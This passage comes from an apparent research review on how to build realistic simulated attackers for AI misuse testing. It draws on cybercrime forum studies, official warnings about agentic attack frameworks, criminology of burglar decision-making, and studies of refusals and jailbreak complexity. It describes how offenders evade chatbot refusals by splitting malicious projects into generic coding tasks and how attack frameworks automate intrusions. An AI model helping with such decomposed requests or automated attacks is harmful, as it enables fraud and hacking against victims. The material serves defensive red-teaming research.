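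They rated the technical level as low in 39.9% of the threads, medium in 28.2% and high in 31.9%. These proportions are a poor guide to how skilled simulated attackers should be. The ratings describe whole conversations, which may include both experts and beginners, and people who join a technical discussion may know more about AI than other offenders.

Dupont and colleagues concluded that criminal use of AI was still at the "experimental curiosity stage" in the first half of 2025. Contributors mentioned 27 AI products made for crime, but only six came up in more than two threads. Ideas for scams seemed more promising than ideas for malware. The scam ideas included a chatbot for rehearsing a deception and synthetic voices with local accents for fraudulent calls.

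### How far to trust what people post

Offenders have good reason to keep profitable methods quiet, and people selling tools have good reason to exaggerate. Some forum contributors are also undercover police or security analysts. Hughes and colleagues offer a reasonable answer to the problem of secrecy. When earlier techniques worked, forum members sold them or wrote guides, so a major advance in AI-assisted crime should have produced a similar market. They found very little sign of one. This is good evidence about people who buy and sell on open forums, but weaker evidence about closed gangs and government hackers.

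Anthropic's records of banned accounts probably include too few cautious offenders. In the forum posts that Dupont and colleagues studied, members warned one another that OpenAI and Anthropic cooperate with the police, and some recommended running open models on their own machines. Anthropic would have no record of misuse by people who took this advice.

On forums, Hughes and colleagues found that AI mostly helps people who are already competent, while Anthropic found dangerous activity among people of all skill levels. Both findings can be right, because Anthropic's risk score doesn't require an attack to succeed, whereas the forum researchers were looking for reports of success. If a novice asks Claude for malware and gets code that doesn't work, Anthropic can record an attempt to develop malware. On a forum, the same novice would appear as someone complaining that the code is useless.

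Hughes and colleagues call laboratory studies of jailbreaks "a poor guide" to how criminals adopt AI, because a well-funded research team can make an attack work that would be too difficult or unprofitable for most offenders. They give the example of Rowhammer, a complex attack that researchers have studied but that is largely absent from ordinary cybercrime. Dupont and colleagues did find forum members sharing academic papers on jailbreaking and discussing whether the methods could help them, although this doesn't show that they used the methods in crimes.

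Many of the useful requests needed no jailbreak. Forum members often broke a project into generic programming tasks, such as writing a script that downloads emails, which a chatbot has little reason to refuse. An automated attacker that sends openly harmful prompts and counts how many the chatbot answers would miss this misuse, even if it reproduced every jailbreak on the forums.

### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

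Hughes and colleagues found no sign of major disruption up to mid-2026, and their advice to governments and industry was "don't panic". Official warnings were more urgent by 24 November, when the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The NCSC blamed "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that direct AI agents through the stages of an attack. Security testers originally developed them to find weaknesses in systems they had permission to attack.

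The FBI issued the American warning on 5 December, in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). "Super intelligence" here means AI, and a Trump administration order tells agencies to use the term, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026). The FBI reported campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, including governments and law enforcement. Another American agency had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

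Timing explains part of the difference. The forum data end on 10 July 2026, and the data that Dupont and colleagues used end a year earlier, so neither study could have detected the autumn attacks. ARTEX, the framework most prominent in both warnings, came out in July 2026, and ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a summary of trade-press coverage, traces its misuse back to at least August.

The attackers may also be different people. The forum researchers studied people who post on forums, many of whom make small sums from spam and scams. The official warnings are based on what happened to victims, whoever attacked them, and the FBI didn't identify any perpetrators. Anthropic's cases suggest that timing isn't the whole explanation. Between December 2025 and August 2026, the company found spies and organised criminals using agents for large parts of their attacks. For most of that period, forum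 members who discussed agents were mainly using them to do administrative chores and run bots.

The warnings also concern vulnerabilities and AI-assisted attacks rather than the total amount of crime. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that British officials described a surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities on 3 November, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. A marked rise in AI-assisted attacks was announced three weeks later. Reports from victims may have taken time to arrive, but AI-assisted attacks can also increase while the total stays the same. For example, if a country has 100 attacks every month and the number involving AI rises from 5 to 40, AI-assisted attacks increase eightfold without any increase in the number of victims.

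Better recognition could also have added to the rise. The FBI first issued an alert about ARTEX on 13 November, and its later announcement lists signs that defenders can look for, such as rapid bursts of queries and the word "artex" in the label that a program sends to a website. Organisations that know these signs will attribute to AI some attacks that they would previously have recorded without mentioning it. An attacker who only used a chatbot to improve a phishing email does not leave these signs.

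The FBI gave no count of incidents. The closest figure in the press coverage is from a search that found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet between 1 June and 24 November. About 90% first appeared after the software was removed from GitHub, a code-sharing site, on 8 October. The count is evidence that the tool spread quickly, but it does not measure attacks, because some of the panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers.

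The official warnings and the forum research largely agree about the nature of the attacks. The NCSC said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". Hughes and colleagues argue that criminals seldom invent techniques and instead adapt mature tools developed by governments, companies and researchers. Such people could plausibly adopt a free framework that already links the steps of an attack. Hughes and colleagues' account of how criminals take up technology still looks sound, but their finding of modest change describes the period before July 2026 and shouldn't be used to forecast 2027.

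The forum members of 2025 often tried to write or find a jailbreak to paste into a chatbot. People using an attack framework choose the targets and supervise, while the software writes the prompts. This difference matters for anyone designing a simulated attacker. The NCSC also reported that attackers combined these frameworks with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers. A test of one developer's refusals can't show what happens when the attacker uses another developer's model.

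### Sexual images and harassment

Hacking takes up most of these records partly because researchers looked for it. The 832-account study includes only accounts that broke Anthropic's rules on cyber activity, and the seven areas in the September report don't include sexual images or harassment. Dupont and colleagues removed threads about pornography and intimate images made without consent, because these came mainly from low-level forums and seemed peripheral to their question. The small number of such cases in the records is not evidence that they are rare.

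Hughes and colleagues did find people selling this kind of abuse. In an advertisement from the second quarter of 2023, a forum member offered to turn pictures of women into nude images for $1 each, or $75 for 90. The researchers see the trade as a sign that safeguards had some effect, since customers would have little reason to pay for something they could easily do themselves. They suggest tracking price changes to measure how well safeguards work. That could help, although prices also depend on demand, competition and the risk of arrest.

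In early 2026, many people no longer needed such a service, because the image generator in Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, produced sexualised images of real people for users with no special skill. Hughes and colleagues consider AI-assisted harassment, particularly of women, a more urgent problem than AI's effect on traditional cybercrime.

An elaborate simulated attacker would add little to a forecast of this sort of misuse. When a system complies with a simple request, almost everyone who tries will succeed, so the harm depends mainly on how many people want to do it. The risk formula of Clymer and colleagues represents this as $a$, the expected number of attempts, which red-teaming can't estimate. None of the studies here estimates it for sexual images or harassment. Surveys of victims might give a better estimate than records of offenders, because a victim can report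 an image without knowing which model produced it.

### Populations and biases compared

| Source | Population and dates | What it measures | Likely biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guru and colleagues | 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse, March 2025 to March 2026 | Techniques people sought help with, and a risk score | Misses users of other models, careful offenders and people who left little detail; changes in detection can look like changes in attackers |
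| Anthropic, September 2026 | Operations that Anthropic disrupted, December 2025 to August 2026 | Detailed histories of individual cases | Favours novel, capable and successful attackers; gives no rates |
| Hughes and colleagues | Open cybercrime forums and chat channels, November 2022 to July 2026 | What members say about using AI | Misses private groups and people who keep successful methods secret; ends before the autumn attacks |
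| Dupont and colleagues | 163 threads on 21 forums, January to July 2025 | Attitudes, products and the technical level of conversations | Omits sexual imagery; may include undercover analysts; depends on an AI search tool to find threads |
| NCSC, as reported by Martin | Organisations in several sectors, September to November 2026 | Attacks that involved AI frameworks | Favours attacks that victims notice, report and can link to AI; may reflect attackers changing tools |
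| FBI | Organisations worldwide, from at least October 2026 | Reported and investigated campaigns | Favours tools with recognisable traces; gives no count and no information about who the attackers are |

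## How offenders search for targets and methods

A simulated attacker has never committed an offence, so its behaviour is a guess at what an offender would notice and choose. Criminologists have studied a similar problem by comparing burglars with law-abiding people who try to think like burglars.

In 1995, Wright, Logie and Decker compared active burglars with a matched control group. They showed people photographs of houses and tested how well they recognised details that matter in a burglary. *Learning on the job* (Nee, van Gelder and colleagues, 2019) summarises these results and those of a similar experiment from 1992. Burglars did best, followed by offenders with no experience of burglary, then police officers, then students. Like a language model, the police officers had learned about burglary without doing it.

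### A burglary on a laptop

Nee and colleagues then studied a whole burglary, from choosing a house to leaving with the goods. They recruited 56 experienced burglars and 50 other offenders from British prisons, and 55 non-offenders through job centres and community centres with food banks. The groups were similar in age, ethnic background, occupation and legitimate income, though 22 of the prisoners had no educational qualifications and all the non-offenders had some.

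Each participant explored a virtual street of five terraced houses, picked one and took as many things from it as they liked. The researchers asked them to treat the task as a real burglary and to remember that someone might disturb them.

| Average or share | Burglars | Other offenders | Non-offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance covered before going in | 115 m | 95 m | 80 m |
| Chose an end-of-terrace house | 73% | 44% | 49% |
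| Entered at the rear | 52% | 38% | 31% |
| Time inside | 8.3 minutes | 8.5 minutes | 6.7 minutes |
| Items taken | 15 | 17 | 20 |
| Value of items taken | €2,571 | €2,597 | €2,927 |

An end-of-terrace house is easier to get in and out of. Two of the five houses were at an end, so someone choosing at random would pick one 40% of the time. Only the burglars clearly preferred these houses, and the two comparison groups chose them little more often than that. The burglars also covered more ground than the non-offenders before choosing, in about the same time. The evidence on rear entry is weaker than Nee and colleagues report. They give a p-value of 0.04 (the chance of seeing differences at least this large if the groups were really alike), but recalculating it from their counts gives about 0.07.

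The non-offenders took the most valuable haul on average, although that difference could be due to chance. They tended to take televisions and computers, which a real burglar would struggle to carry down the street unnoticed. Burglars searched for small items. Fourteen or 15 burglars found each of the ring, necklace and passport in a jewellery box inside a filing cabinet, compared with six non-offenders. If we judged participants by the value of what they took, much as researchers judge simulated attackers by their attack success rate, the non-offenders would rank highest.

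The study may exaggerate how different burglars are. The researchers decided who counted as an expert partly by what prisoners said during the virtual burglary and in the interview afterwards. A prisoner who had burgled many houses but couldn't talk about it knowledgeably was less likely to be counted as an expert.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *New methods for examining expertise in burglars in natural and simulated environments*, Nee, White and colleagues tested whether people burgle a virtual house as they would a real one. Six ex-burglars and six students did a mock burglary in a real house and another in a simple copy of it on a laptop. In both, every ex-burglar went in at the back and every student at the front.

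The burglars differed from the students much less in the laptop simulation than in the real house, although the researchers describe behaviour in the two houses as almost identical. In the real house, burglars spent a median of 58% of their time in the areas with the most valuable items, compared with 20% for students. On the laptop, the figures were 44% and 37%. The researchers thought the basic graphics made it a little too obvious what to steal. Twelve people are too few to confirm this, but a bare simulation plausibly helps beginners look more skilled, because it removes the clutter that experts have learned to ignore. A simulated attacker given a named target and a short list of tools gets the same kind of help.

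### What burglars learn from practice

Nee and colleagues attribute these differences to expertise, in the sense that psychologists use for chess players and pianists. With practice, people notice relevant things without trying, remember familiar patterns and how to respond to them, and act automatically. A burglar might take in an open window, a dark hall and an alley behind the house all at once, much as a driver takes in a junction.

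Much of this searching takes little conscious thought. *Expert decision making in burglars* (2006) reports interviews with 50 experienced burglars. Of these, 45 had a predictable way of searching a house, and 37 used words, without prompting, that suggested their searches were automatic. The skill also develops early. *The Development of Dysfunctional Expertise in Burglars* (Meenaghan, 2020) compared 37 burglars aged 18 to 21 with 33 older ones and found signs of expertise in both groups, though the older men were better at searching and at spotting valuable goods.

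Knowledge that people use without thinking is hard to put into words, so a language model probably can't learn all of it from text. Offenders' own accounts can also mislead. *PAUSED for Thought* (Taylor, 2017) describes an earlier American study in which burglars' later accounts made their crimes sound rational and well planned. When the researchers visited the sites with them, many of the burglaries turned out to have been spontaneous and disorganised.

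Taylor took two convicted burglars to burglary hotspots in an English city and recorded them thinking aloud as they looked for houses. One estimated that he had committed about 700 burglaries, and the other 20 to 30. Both were optimistic about a house until they saw something that counted against it. They assessed whether it was profitable, accessible, uninterruptible, surveillable, escapable or dishonourable to burgle, which Taylor abbreviates as PAUSED. Their judgements changed with the weather, signs that someone was home, and tools lying around. Two men can't represent burglars in general, but a simulation that fixes all the facts at the start would miss this sort of change.

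Experienced burglars can judge houses quickly because they use few cues. With one rule of thumb, called "take the best", the burglar checks the most important cue first and, if it favours one house, chooses that house and ignores the other cues. Suppose the cues, in order of importance, are whether the house is empty, whether the back is easy to reach, and whether the owners look rich. House A is empty but hard to reach and shabby, while house B is occupied but easy to reach and expensive. A burglar using take the best chooses A on the first cue. A burglar who adds up all the cues, with three points for an empty house and two each for easy access and apparent wealth, gives A three points and B four, and so chooses B.

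When researchers asked people which of two homes was more likely to be burgled, burglars' answers fitted take the best, which means deciding by the most important cue that distinguishes the homes. Graduate students' answers fitted the adding rule, which combines all the cues. Police officers also used take the best, but they ranked the cues differently from burglars. A simulated attacker could therefore use the same rule as burglars and still choose different homes because it ranks the cues differently. Prompts that tell a model to weigh every factor step by step push it towards the adding rule.

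### Searching familiar ground

Patricia and Paul Brantingham's crime pattern theory explains where offenders come across their targets. Like everyone else, offenders spend most of their time on ordinary routines that take them between a few places, such as home, work and friends' houses. These places and the routes between them make up the offender's awareness space. The theory predicts that offenders commit most of their crimes where this space contains suitable targets.

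*Burglary in London* (2019) reviews studies of detected burglaries, all of which found that offenders are more likely to target areas near their homes. But nearby areas are also easier to reach, so these results don't show whether knowing the area or convenience matters more. Police records may also overstate the pattern if people who offend near home are easier to catch.

Offenders' former homes help separate the effects of convenience and familiarity. *A Sentimental Journey to Crime* (Bernasco, 2010) found that people who committed robbery, burglary, assault or theft from vehicles were more likely to target areas where they lived or had once lived than similar areas elsewhere. A former neighbourhood is often no longer convenient, but people still know it. *Family Matters* (Menting et al., 2016) explains that awareness space, the area a person knows, changes only gradually after a move because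 people don't immediately forget where they used to live. They may also go back to see friends, so memory might not be the whole explanation.

*Leveraging Mobility Flows from Location Technology Platforms to Test Crime Pattern Theory* (2020) tests the theory on a larger scale by comparing crime in San Francisco, Philadelphia and Chicago with the movements of people who check in to places on their phones. This comparison can separate the effect of busy places from that of busy routes, but the data cover the general public, so they don't show which places a particular offender knows.

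### The discrete choice model

Bernasco and other criminologists test these ideas with a discrete choice model. Economists originally developed it, and Bernasco notes that researchers have also used it to study where people shop and where anglers fish. The model gives each possible target $j$ a utility for offender $i$:

$$U_{ij}=V_{ij}+\varepsilon_{ij},\qquad V_{ij}=\beta_1x_{ij1}+\beta_2x_{ij2}+\cdots$$

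Each $x$ is something researchers can measure, such as the value of the goods or whether the offender has lived in the area. Each $\beta$ is the weight that offenders give it. The last term, $\varepsilon_{ij}$, covers everything the researchers can't see. The offender picks the target with the highest utility. In the standard version, the multinomial logit, this makes the probability of choosing target $j$

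$$P_{ij}=\frac{e^{V_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{V_{ik}}}$$

Suppose a burglar has two targets. Target A is in a familiar area and contains £1,000 of goods, while target B is in an unfamiliar area and contains £3,000. Let familiarity add 1.5 to $V$, and each £1,000 add 0.4. Then $V_A=1.5+0.4=1.9$ and $V_B=3\times0.4=1.2$, so

$$P_A=\frac{e^{1.9}}{e^{1.9}+e^{1.2}}\approx0.67$$

The burglar chooses A, the poorer target, two times in three. If both areas were unfamiliar, that chance would fall to 31%. With these invented weights, familiarity is worth as much to the burglar as an extra £3,750 of goods.

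In a real study, researchers work backwards from the recorded crimes to find the weights that make those crimes most likely. The weights describe a pattern of choices, but not how anyone made them. A burglar who never thinks of unfamiliar areas and one who considers them but feels safer in familiar ones would both produce a large weight on familiarity.

### Familiar tools and tricks

In AI misuse, a person's awareness space would be the tools, forums and tricks they already know. Someone who uses a chatbot at work would probably try it for a fraud before looking for a better one, and someone who learned a jailbreak on one system would try it on the next. Criminologists developed the theory for streets and neighbourhoods, so this is only an analogy, but it fits what Hughes and colleagues saw on crime forums, where many members took up Claude for coding in the same months as legitimate programmers.

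*Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime*, a 2019 review, instead likens awareness space to the reconnaissance stage of a cyberattack, when bots collect email addresses or malware scans nearby devices for weaknesses. That seems a poorer match, because reconnaissance is a deliberate search for targets the attacker doesn't know yet, while people build up an awareness space without meaning to as they go about their lives.

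The analogy is weakest on speed. Getting to know a neighbourhood takes months, but thousands of people can learn a new trick overnight from one forum post, and scanning software can find targets in places its user has never heard of. Even so, people first have to come across the post or the software.

Researchers could test the idea with a discrete choice model in which the options are AI tools and the variables include price, how often each tool refuses, and whether the person has used it before. No single developer has the data for this because each sees only its own users. A developer could run a smaller test on its own banned accounts by checking whether people first try methods they have used before or those most likely to work.

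If familiarity does matter, most simulated attackers are unrealistic, because the language models behind them were trained on text about far more jailbreaks, programming languages and frauds than any one person has read about. Giving a model a beginner persona doesn't remove that information. Experimenters could give it a short list of tools and methods and reject any attempt that uses others, but they would need evidence from real users to choose the list.

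### CrimeMind and the map of crime

*CrimeMind* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to simulate where crimes happen in four American cities. The simulation divided each city into small census areas and included 4,000 citizens, 1,000 potential criminals and 500 police officers per city. At each of 50 steps, a simple statistical rule moved each potential criminal to a new place or one they had visited before. The language model then decided whether they offended.

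Its prompt follows routine activity theory. The model first assesses the agent's motive from a profile that includes race, criminal record and past movements. Next it identifies which people nearby would make suitable targets. Then it estimates how well guarded the place is, using the number of police, local income and poverty, and a safety score that another model assigned to street photographs. Finally it uses these assessments to return a yes or no, a target and an explanation.

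The prompt asks the model to act as "an expert criminologist" and predict what an offender would do. Zeng and colleagues hoped this would reduce direct imitation of unethical behaviour. If the model follows the instruction, its decisions reflect what a criminologist might expect, and a criminologist, like a police officer, may rank the cues differently from a burglar.

Zeng and colleagues checked the simulation by counting how many of the 20% of areas with the most recorded crimes were also in the simulation's top 20%. A random ranking would put about 20% of those areas in its top 20%.

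| City | CrimeMind | Best of the other methods | Agents that decide at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 52% | 42% | 29% |
| Dallas | 47% | 35% | 25% |
| Los Angeles | 41% | 30% | 26% |
| New York | 38% | 33% | 22% |

This is a real improvement, though CrimeMind still missed about half or more of the worst areas. It did less well on the overall distribution of crime, where a simpler simulation with fixed rules beat it on one standard measure in both Chicago and Los Angeles. Without the routine activity steps, the share of Chicago's worst areas that CrimeMind identified fell from 52% to 36%, but its score for the overall distribution improved slightly.

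Zeng and colleagues also note that CrimeMind's criminals offend closer to home than those in the older simulations, which is more realistic. But the language model doesn't control where the criminals go. Some or all of this result could come from the movement rule, which keeps sending them back to places they have already visited.

Simulated offenders can reach places where real crimes happened without deciding whether to offend. In *Simulating Offender Mobility*, Rosés, Kadar and colleagues (2020) compared 35 ways of moving such agents around New York, none of which used a language model. They counted how many real crime locations the agents passed for the distance they travelled. The best methods sent agents to popular places, using taxi trips or past crimes to choose the part of the city.

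A better test of the decisions is whether they change correctly when circumstances change. Zeng and colleagues simulated a policing plan in Dallas that sent more officers to high-crime areas and arrested the ten most active criminals at every step. Simulated crime fell by 34%. But if the arrested criminals stayed out of the simulation, the arrests alone would have reduced the number of active criminals by about a quarter on average over the 50 steps, and removed the most active ones. Much of the fall could therefore have happened even if the remaining criminals ignored the police. The simulated hotspots did match Dallas's crime records from 2021 to 2024 better with the plan (50%) than without it (46%).

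### Students, GPT-4o and decoy computers

*Analysis of Large Language and Instance-Based Learning Models in Mimicking Human Cyber-Attack* (Sharma, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) compared people and models in a hacking game called HackIT. The human attackers, 84 students at an Indian technical university, had ten minutes to steal a file from as many computers as they could. Half the computers were honeypots, decoys that look like real systems. The networks had either 40 or 500 computers, in one of two layouts.

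GPT-4o and an instance-based learning model played the same game. The learning model imitates human memory: it stores earlier choices and their results, and chooses by recalling similar ones. One setting controls how fast its memories fade, and another adds noise so that it doesn't always choose the same way.

In the small networks, GPT-4o came very close to the students. In one layout, both broke into 25 computers. In the large network with the same layout, GPT-4o broke into 25 and the students into 19. However, Sharma and colleagues tried nine combinations of randomness settings and highlighted different ones for different results. In the small network with that layout, GPT-4o matched the students' total with one combination, their number of real computers with a second, and their number of honeypots with a third. They don't report a single combination that matched the students on all three.

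Sharma and colleagues conclude that the memory model was closer to the students than GPT-4o was, with an average squared error of 0.73 against 2.37. But the two errors seem to be in different units. GPT-4o's error comes from whole numbers that look like totals for a group of players, since in one case the students broke into 45 computers on a network of 40. The memory model's squared errors include 0.3136, which is the square of 0.56. Two whole numbers can't differ by 0.56, so this is probably a gap between averages.

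If so, the ranking may be wrong. With about 21 students per network, the six-computer gap in the large network is less than 0.3 computers per student. That is a squared error of about 0.08, compared with 1.35 for the memory model on the same network. In any case, two players can break into the same number of computers without choosing the same ones, so totals are weak evidence of how they searched.

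### Professional testers and an AI agent

The software security company GrammaTech compared human penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems, with an AI agent doing the same task. The comparison appears in a short conference abstract, *Comparing the Cognitive Vulnerabilities of Human Pen-Testers to an LLM* (Inoue and Fry, 2026). Inoue and Fry looked for 13 biases, including the sunk cost fallacy (carrying on because of what you have already spent) and the gambler's fallacy (thinking a run of luck changes the odds of the next try).

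The agent seemed much more prone than people to base rate neglect, or ignoring how common something is. Suppose only one of 100 servers holds anything valuable, and that server and ten others are labeled "payroll". An attacker who neglects the base rate would see the label and be confident of a find, though the chance is one in 11. The abstract gives no sample sizes or measurements, so we can't tell how large the difference was.

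GrammaTech's *Comparing the Cognitive Vulnerabilities of Human and AI Based Penetration Testers* explains that people mostly looked at the visible part of a web page and opened hidden sections only when they seemed useful. The AI agent read the page's entire source code, including the hidden parts, as soon as the page loaded. One defence used a harshly worded pop-up to discourage attackers at a particular moment. The pop-up did not discourage the agent at that moment because it had already read the warning when the page loaded.

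An AI agent of this kind is a poor stand-in for a person searching a website by hand, but it may be quite a good one for someone who has an AI agent do the search, as many attackers did in autumn 2026. That person still chooses the victim, the tool and the instructions, and those choices may follow human habits even when the search doesn't.

### Right choices for the wrong reasons

A simulation that only matches where crimes happen is enough for some purposes. A city deciding where to send patrols next month needs an accurate map, and it hardly matters whether the simulated burglars think like real ones. But a developer who wants to predict how attackers will respond to a new safeguard also needs the simulation to reproduce how they make decisions, because people who make the same choices today for different reasons may respond differently to the safeguard.

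Psychologists have also found that language models learn differently from people in simpler tasks. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) studied tasks in which people learn from the results of their own choices. Overall, language models chose much as people do, but for a different reason. The models gave far too much weight to the latest result. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that five models made close to the best possible choices, but also learned differently from people.

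Suppose a chatbot has helped a fraudster nine times and then refuses once. A simulated fraudster that bases its choice mostly on the last result would switch to another chatbot, while a real one who considers all ten might stay. The two could still use the first chatbot equally often over a year. A developer who compared only the yearly totals would think the simulation was accurate and would overestimate how many people leave after a single refusal.

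To tell such attackers apart, researchers need situations where the possible reasons lead to different choices. For example, the area around an offender's former home is familiar but may no longer be convenient. For AI misuse, researchers could study people who have just switched chatbots. If familiarity matters, they should start with tricks that worked on the old system, even when better ones for the new system are easy to find.

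Researchers may also be able to make simulated attackers choose for the same reasons as real ones. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) gives language models explicit rules from psychology and economics for changing their beliefs. One rule uses evidence ideally, and another shifts beliefs towards what the person would like to be true. Large models could follow these rules reliably, but smaller ones often struggled. A simulated attacker could follow the take-the-best rule in the same way, but researchers would still have to find out which cues real attackers check and in what order. Researchers studying burglary needed decades of interviews and experiments with burglars to learn this.

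## How much effort attackers make and when they give up

An offender who has found a target and a method still has to decide whether the crime is worth the effort. A simulated attacker seldom faces this decision, because the experimenter has already set its budget. Research on the economics of cybercrime suggests that many attacks never happen because they wouldn't be profitable.

### Why most possible attacks never happen

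Attackers can't try every method on every user, as Herley points out in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*. Two billion people were online at the time, so even two million cybercriminals would have a thousand users each, far too many to attack that persistently. Security engineers have traditionally imagined one defender facing one attacker who tries every method until something works, so the defender has to block them all. Yet most users ignore most security advice and still escape regular harm.

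Herley's explanation is that criminals who want money have to make a profit on average:

$$E[G]-C>0$$

Here $E[G]$ is the average gain per attack, counting the failures, and $C$ is the cost, which includes finding victims and turning access into money. If attacks cost nothing, criminals would attack everyone all the time, and spam would crowd out all other traffic. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a dog's name, which may occasionally unlock its owner's bank account. Learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts they unlocked would be worth.

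Some attacks, such as phishing, cost little more to send to a million people than to a thousand. Herley calls these scalable. Others need work on each victim, so criminals have to tell in advance who is worth the trouble. If one person in 10,000 is a worthwhile victim and a criminal needs one success in every 20 attacks, they must find a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among worthwhile victims as among other people:

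$$\frac{1/20}{1/10{,}000}=500$$

For comparison, by the figures Herley cites, a mammogram is only about 14.5 times as likely to be positive for a woman with cancer as for a woman without it.

Breaking into an account doesn't guarantee any money. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so a thief with a stolen password needs a money mule, someone who receives the transfer and forwards the money in a form that can't be reversed. Each mule can handle one or two transfers, and Herley argues that the difficulty of recruiting mules limits this kind of theft more than the difficulty of stealing passwords. The owners of a botnet that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned $2.7 million from it.

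These limits apply to people who want money. A spy or a stalker may have everything they wanted as soon as they get in. For financial crime, though, a successful red-team attack shows only that one step is possible, not whether the whole crime would be profitable.

### The work-averse attacker

Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, use similar reasoning to predict when criminals who attack large numbers of computers will adopt new methods. These criminals rely on exploits, programs that take advantage of flaws in software. A new exploit is expensive to develop, but an old one costs very little to keep using, and it earns money until people update their computers. If a fraction $\theta$ of $N$ computers has the flaw and owners fix it at a rate $\lambda$, the number still vulnerable after time $t$ is

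$$N\theta e^{-\lambda t}$$

Suppose it takes 180 days for 90% of owners to install a fix. Half the computers are then still vulnerable after 54 days, and a quarter after 108. For much of that time, the attacker has little reason to pay for something new. The model gives the best time to switch as

$$T^*=\frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(\frac{C}{r}-\frac{\delta}{\lambda+\delta}\,\Delta\theta\,N\right)$$

where $C$ is the cost of the new exploit, $r$ the revenue from each computer, $\Delta\theta$ the extra fraction of computers it would open up, and $\delta$ the rate at which the attacker discounts future income. The formula applies when the expression in brackets is at least 1. Attackers wait longer when a new exploit is expensive, and less long when it reaches many computers that the old one couldn't. If new exploits cost nothing, they have no reason to wait. The tireless attacker of traditional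 security is therefore a special case of this model, in which work is free.

Allodi and colleagues tested the model on records that the security company Symantec had collected from more than a million computers. The 2013 dataset has about 2.3 million observations, each describing two successive attacks on similar machines. The model predicts that the second attack will usually exploit the same flaw as the first, sometimes a flaw in another version of the same software, and almost never a different flaw in the same version.

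Repeated use of the same flaw was the most common pattern in all four software categories. Even among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% used the same exploit. The rest of the predicted order held for plug-ins, but the results for servers were too close to show whether it held there. The order was reversed for Internet Explorer because of a single pair of flaws that attackers could exploit with almost the same code. That exception fits the theory rather well, since the second exploit took almost no extra work.

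The evidence is suggestive, but the model explained only about 10% of the variation in the number of computers attacked. Allodi and colleagues acknowledge that attackers might also reuse old exploits because few people can write new ones, or because suppliers are hard to find. They also studied only mass attackers, not the specialised groups that pursue a few valuable targets.

If people who misuse AI are work-averse too, someone with a working jailbreak will keep using it and won't look for another until it fails. An automated attacker that researchers reward for variety keeps looking for new jailbreaks even after one works, so the number of different jailbreaks it finds is a poor estimate of the number people use.

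### What people do after one refusal

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured how refusals affect people's willingness to continue a conversation, based on whether they sent another message. People who send risky requests tend to leave sooner whatever the answer, so simply comparing refused users with other users would be misleading. Kireyev instead used the randomness in chatbots' answers. The same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes complies with a nearly identical one, which creates something close to an experiment.

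The study covered 15 models in two public collections of chats, with some models appearing in more than one pool of users. It produced precise estimates for 13 combinations of model and pool. A refusal reduced the share of users who sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points in seven of these combinations and had no clear effect in the other six. The adjustment made a big difference for some models. For example, users of Koala-13b were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal, but after the adjustment only about 3 points of this seemed to be due to the refusal itself, and even that could have been chance.

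The effect also depended on who was using the model. Refusals by GPT-4o led to a drop of 7.6 points in a sample of general traffic and 2.9 points in a pool selected for risky requests. In one pool of GPT-3.5 users, most messages people wrote after a refusal repeated or escalated the original request.

These figures make it look fairly realistic for a simulated attacker to continue after its first refusal, but they don't justify hundreds of further attempts. Suppose 70% of people send another message after each ordinary answer and 60% do after each refusal, however long the conversation gets. Then 2.8% of people would continue after ten ordinary answers in a row, compared with 0.6% after ten refusals. Kireyev measured only the first step, so we don't know whether real users become more discouraged with each refusal or whether those who remain are unusually stubborn.

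The users were also mostly enthusiasts and testers on sites connected with research, and nobody knows how many intended harm. Someone who stopped writing may have given up, started a new chat or switched to another model.

### How complex real jailbreaks are

Another possible sign of effort is the complexity of what people write. In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) collected 2.2 million conversations from six public datasets, including two from red-teaming events at the hacking conference DEF CON. They defined a jailbreak as any conversation that produces harmful, toxic or inappropriate content, whatever the user intended.

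The study used software that scores text for toxicity from 0 to 1. It counted a conversation as an attempted jailbreak if the user's side scored above 0.5, and as a successful one if the chatbot's side did too. This gave 110,229 attempts, of which 36,288 succeeded. The study then compared jailbreaks with normal conversations in a more balanced sample of 103,981, using measures such as length, variety of vocabulary, readability and how far a computer could compress the text.

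They expressed each difference as Cliff's delta:

$$\delta=P(X>Y)-P(X<Y)$$

Here $X$ and $Y$ are scores drawn at random from two groups. A value of 0 means neither group tends to score higher, and 1 means $X$ is always higher. The average over 36 comparisons was 0.016. Positive and negative differences could cancel in that average, but only three comparisons exceeded 0.15 in either direction. The largest was for length, at 0.20. If ties are rare, this means a message from a successful jailbreak was longer than a normal one about 60% of the time.

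Creo and colleagues conclude that real jailbreaks only get so complex, perhaps because human ingenuity is limited, and that this casts doubt on the idea of an endless arms race. Their definition of a jailbreak is too weak to support this. A user who writes an obscene story with a chatbot may count as a jailbreaker, while one who politely asks for ransomware counts as normal. A criminal who breaks a project into ordinary programming tasks, as many forum members did, also counts as normal.

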